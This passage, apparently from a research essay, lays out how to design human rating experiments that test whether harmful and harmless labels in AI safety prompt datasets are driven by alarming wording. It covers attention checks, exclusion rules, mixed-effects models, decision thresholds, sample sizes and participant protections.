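- Three are attention checks, which look like prompts but tell the rater to choose a particular number.

After the ratings, each rater sees one pair of requests from every set, one harmful and one harmless, and must pick the more harmful one. Both requests in a pair have alarming wording or both have plain wording. For each set, half the raters see the alarming pair and half see the plain pair, which gives 30 choices per pair in each population. The forced choice is good at detecting small differences, while the ratings show where each request falls on the scale. The forced choice has to come last because it reveals the purpose of the experiment.

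### Instructions, checks and exclusions

The study's description should mention requests to AI systems but not alarming words. An example of a harmless request with an alarming verb would teach raters the answer, so the examples should illustrate the rule using only plain wording. This departs from Schütze's advice to tell people, with examples, which considerations are irrelevant.

Schütze also recommends a separate "not sure" option, so that people don't use the middle of the scale to express doubt, and making every answer take the same amount of work. If only a "harmful" rating opens a box asking for reasons, people in a hurry will soon rate more requests harmless to skip the box.

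Questions about the raters should come after the rating task. In *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), some annotators talked with a chatbot about their own experience before rating ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. They gave an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the other annotators. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They consider this less likely because disagreement rose too, but disagreement would also rise if only some people guessed the study's purpose.

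People who write the prompts shouldn't rate them. The annotators in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) didn't know which model had produced a response and never judged responses to prompts they had written.

Attention checks catch people who aren't reading. Li and colleagues excluded eight of 108 participants for failing at least one of three checks, and the toxicity survey in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) also discarded answers from people who finished too quickly. But people who pass the checks can still answer inconsistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, reanalysed the PluriHarms ratings and found that the same person's scores for two equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. This figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, which the researchers themselves judged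 to be equivalent. The repeated fillers don't require that judgement because their wording is identical.

Removing inconsistent raters can change the labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the less consistent raters, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half had also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful. Some of this may be an artefact, since a person who rates nearly everything 95 has little room to be inconsistent. It is safer to exclude people only for failed attention checks or implausible speed, and to report how the results change without the inconsistent raters.

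Researchers should also avoid excluding participants for giving unexpected answers. Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016), in *SNAP judgments*, excluded anyone who chose the expected sentence less than 60% of the time. That rule makes sense for English sentences, where most people chose the expected one nearly every time, but in a study of harm it could remove people who sincerely disagree.

### A model with random effects

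Each population produces 60 × 24 = 1,440 ratings of test prompts, but these aren't 1,440 independent pieces of evidence. A strict rater pushes up 24 of them, and an unusual set affects 60. A mixed-effects model gives both their own terms:

rating = baseline + harm + wording + harm × wording + rater + set + noise

The terms for rater and set are random effects, meaning the model treats these raters and sets as samples from larger groups. The model should also let the effects of harm and wording vary across raters and sets, since some people will react to "hack" more than others. The forced choices need a logistic version of the model, which predicts the probability that a rater picks the harmful request.

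Leaving out the rater term can make weak evidence look very strong. Munir and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 for their difference in harm ratings when each annotator counts once. The p-value was about 0.00004 when they treated all 1,040 ratings as independent.

The number of sets matters as much as the number of raters. Suppose the effect of wording differs between sets with a standard deviation of 1 point. Its average over 24 sets then has a standard error of at least 1/√24, or about 0.2 points, however many raters take part. Li and colleagues studied which features make a prompt seem harmful, using a model that allowed for differences between raters but had no random term for prompts. They found 36 significant features with only 150 prompts, and some of these would probably not be significant in a model with random terms for both raters and prompts.

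### Keeping, regrading or dropping a pair

The researcher should publish the decision rule before collecting any data, so that nobody can drop inconvenient pairs afterwards. One possible rule is:

| Result for a pair | Decision |
|---|---|
| At least 24 of 30 people in each population pick the request labelled harmful, and the average ratings are above 3.5 for that request and below 2.5 for the other | Keep both labels |
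| At least 24 of 30 pick it in each population, but the averages miss those limits | Regrade: keep the order, and replace the two labels with average ratings |
| Fewer than 24 of 30 pick it in either population | Drop the pair from the two-way dataset, and publish its ratings separately as disputed |

If all 30 people were guessing, 24 or more would pick the expected request in fewer than one in a thousand pairs. If 90% of a population would pick it, the pair passes about 97% of the time. The thresholds of 2.5 and 3.5 are set apart because an average of 15 ratings is imprecise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average has a margin of error of about half a point.

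The 80% threshold is a judgment call, and a company that wants to filter only undisputed requests might choose 95%.

If wording has a large effect, it can remain a confound even when every pair passes. The researcher should then include all four versions of each request in the dataset.

### How many raters and items are enough?

Li and colleagues paid $15 an hour, and their participants took a median of 65 minutes to answer 60 questions about themselves and rate more than 150 prompts. This experiment asks each rater for 48 ratings and 24 choices, which might take half an hour. At the same hourly rate, 120 raters would cost about $900 before the recruitment platform's fees. That is affordable for 24 sets, but rating a dataset of thousands of prompts this way would be expensive.

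Mahowald and colleagues proposed a much smaller test for linguists. They first drew 100 contrasts at random from the same volumes of *Linguistic Inquiry* that Sprouse and colleagues had sampled, wrote 12 sentence pairs for each, and tested them with ratings and forced choices. Both tasks supported the published judgment for 89 of the contrasts, and at least one task did for 95. For two contrasts, the forced-choice results significantly contradicted the published judgment.

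They then used these results to work out what a handful of people can show. A linguist who is confident that one type of sentence is better than another asks five people who don't know the hypothesis to each judge a different pair of examples. The linguist can stop there if all five choose the expected sentence, but needs a larger experiment if anyone disagrees.

The arithmetic combines the five answers with what the 100 contrasts showed about published judgments in general. That prior knowledge is a beta distribution with parameters 5.9 and 1.1, which is roughly equivalent to having already asked seven people, of whom six agreed. Five more agreements give

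expected agreement = (5.9 + 5) / (5.9 + 1.1 + 5) = 10.9 / 12 ≈ 0.91

with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1. (The paper's abstract says 93%, but its table and this calculation give 91%.) When Mahowald and colleagues repeatedly drew five answers from their own data, about 54% of contrasts came out unanimous, and almost none of those went the other way in the full experiment. The test does send some good contrasts on to a larger study. Even when more than 90% of people preferred the expected sentence, five answers were unanimous only 77% of the time.

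A safety researcher can use the same procedure but not the same prior, which describes English sentences that had already been published. If every level of agreement is equally likely beforehand, five unanimous answers give an expected agreement of 6/7, or 86%, with a 95% interval that starts at about 61%. That is enough for a first screen, which takes 2,500 choices for 500 pairs, compared with 30,000 for 30 choices per pair in each of two populations. The screen doesn't work if the researcher keeps asking new groups of five until one is unanimous.

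The number of items per rater matters too. *How a Simple Increase in the Number of Items* (Schoenmakers, 2025) reanalysed 52 datasets about "islands", parts of a sentence whose contents are hard to ask about, as in the awkward question "What do you worry if the lawyer forgot at the office?" These experiments have the same two-by-two design, but most showed each person only two sentences per condition. Their reliability, the share of the variation in people's average scores that reflects lasting differences between them instead of noise, averaged 0.66, which counts as moderate. Only 15 of the 52 datasets reached 0.75, the usual standard for "good".

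Schoenmakers projected that six items per condition would raise the average to 0.84 and bring 46 datasets up to the standard, so the worked design uses six. The projection assumes that extra items behave like the existing ones and that people don't get bored. The projection also concerns how well a study measures a person's general level of rating, but a rater's sensitivity to alarming words is a difference between two averages, so its measurement will be less precise.

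Schoenmakers would also use two fillers for every test item, or 48 fillers instead of 24. Li and colleagues' participants got through far more prompts than that, so a researcher worried that raters will guess the experiment's purpose could add the extra fillers.

### Clear cases, technical requests and upsetting ones

Linzen and Oseki propose testing only disputed contrasts, which would avoid spending money to confirm that people find bomb instructions more harmful than yoga. But someone has to decide which cases are clear. Five people, including two of the authors, sorted Mahowald and colleagues' 100 contrasts into obvious and non-obvious ones, and pairs of them agreed only 68% of the time on average. After discussing their differences, they agreed on a classification in which 98% of the obvious contrasts succeeded in the forced choice, compared with 86% of the others. So clear cases rarely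 fail, but one person's judgment isn't a good guide to which cases are clear. A five-person screen like this is a cheap way to identify them.

Ordinary raters are a poor choice for dangerous technical requests. One participant in PluriHarms rated one technical request 100 and another 0, though Ghafouri and colleagues considered the two equivalent. They think the rater was responding to surface wording, but the rater may not have understood what either request would make possible. Such requests should go to specialists, who can serve as the second population. Schütze and Sprouse mention a comparison of linguists to wine tasters, who learn to notice differences that other people miss. But specialists may share a professional bias, so they shouldn't be the people who wrote the labels.

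Reading harmful text can harm participants, so the experiment limits their exposure by showing only the requests and not the answers. The researcher can also leave out topics such as child abuse, warn people beforehand, and let them stop without losing pay. An ethics board should review the plan, as one did for PluriHarms. These protections may bias the results, because the people who leave could be those who have suffered the harm in question. The researcher should therefore report how many people left and at which prompts.

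### What a survey can test

A survey can't settle a moral question, so a pair that fails the decision rule may still have the right label. What the experiment can test is a narrower set of claims about a dataset:

| Claim about the dataset | Can this experiment test it? |
|---|---|
| The request labelled harmful is the worse one in its pair, according to these populations | Yes, with the forced choice |
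| One cut-off separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones | Yes, with the ratings |
| Alarming words don't drive people's judgments | Yes, with the effect of wording |
| The labels in the rest of the dataset are equally good | Only if the tested requests are a random sample of it |
| All raters understand the rule in the same way | Only partly |
| The rule captures what harm really is | No |
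| A model was honest or dishonest | No, because raters can't see what it believed |
| A steering vector made from the labels represents harm | No, because the experiment doesn't measure activations |

To test the claim about the rest of the dataset, the researcher could draw 24 harmful requests at random and write the other three versions of each. This would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If two of the 24 sets failed, the rate in the whole dataset could be between about 1% and 27%.

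Different readings of the rule are hard to detect because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone can misread a criterion and still apply it consistently. A rater who thinks "spy on" covers looking up a colleague's public profile will give the same answer every time. Interviewing a few raters about their reasons would reveal more of these cases than adding another hundred raters.

The last claim in the table needs a second experiment, which could reuse the same prompts. The researcher would run all four versions through a model and subtract the harmless activations from the harmful ones separately for each wording. If the two resulting vectors point in nearly the same direction, alarming words didn't produce that direction, though the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests still might have.
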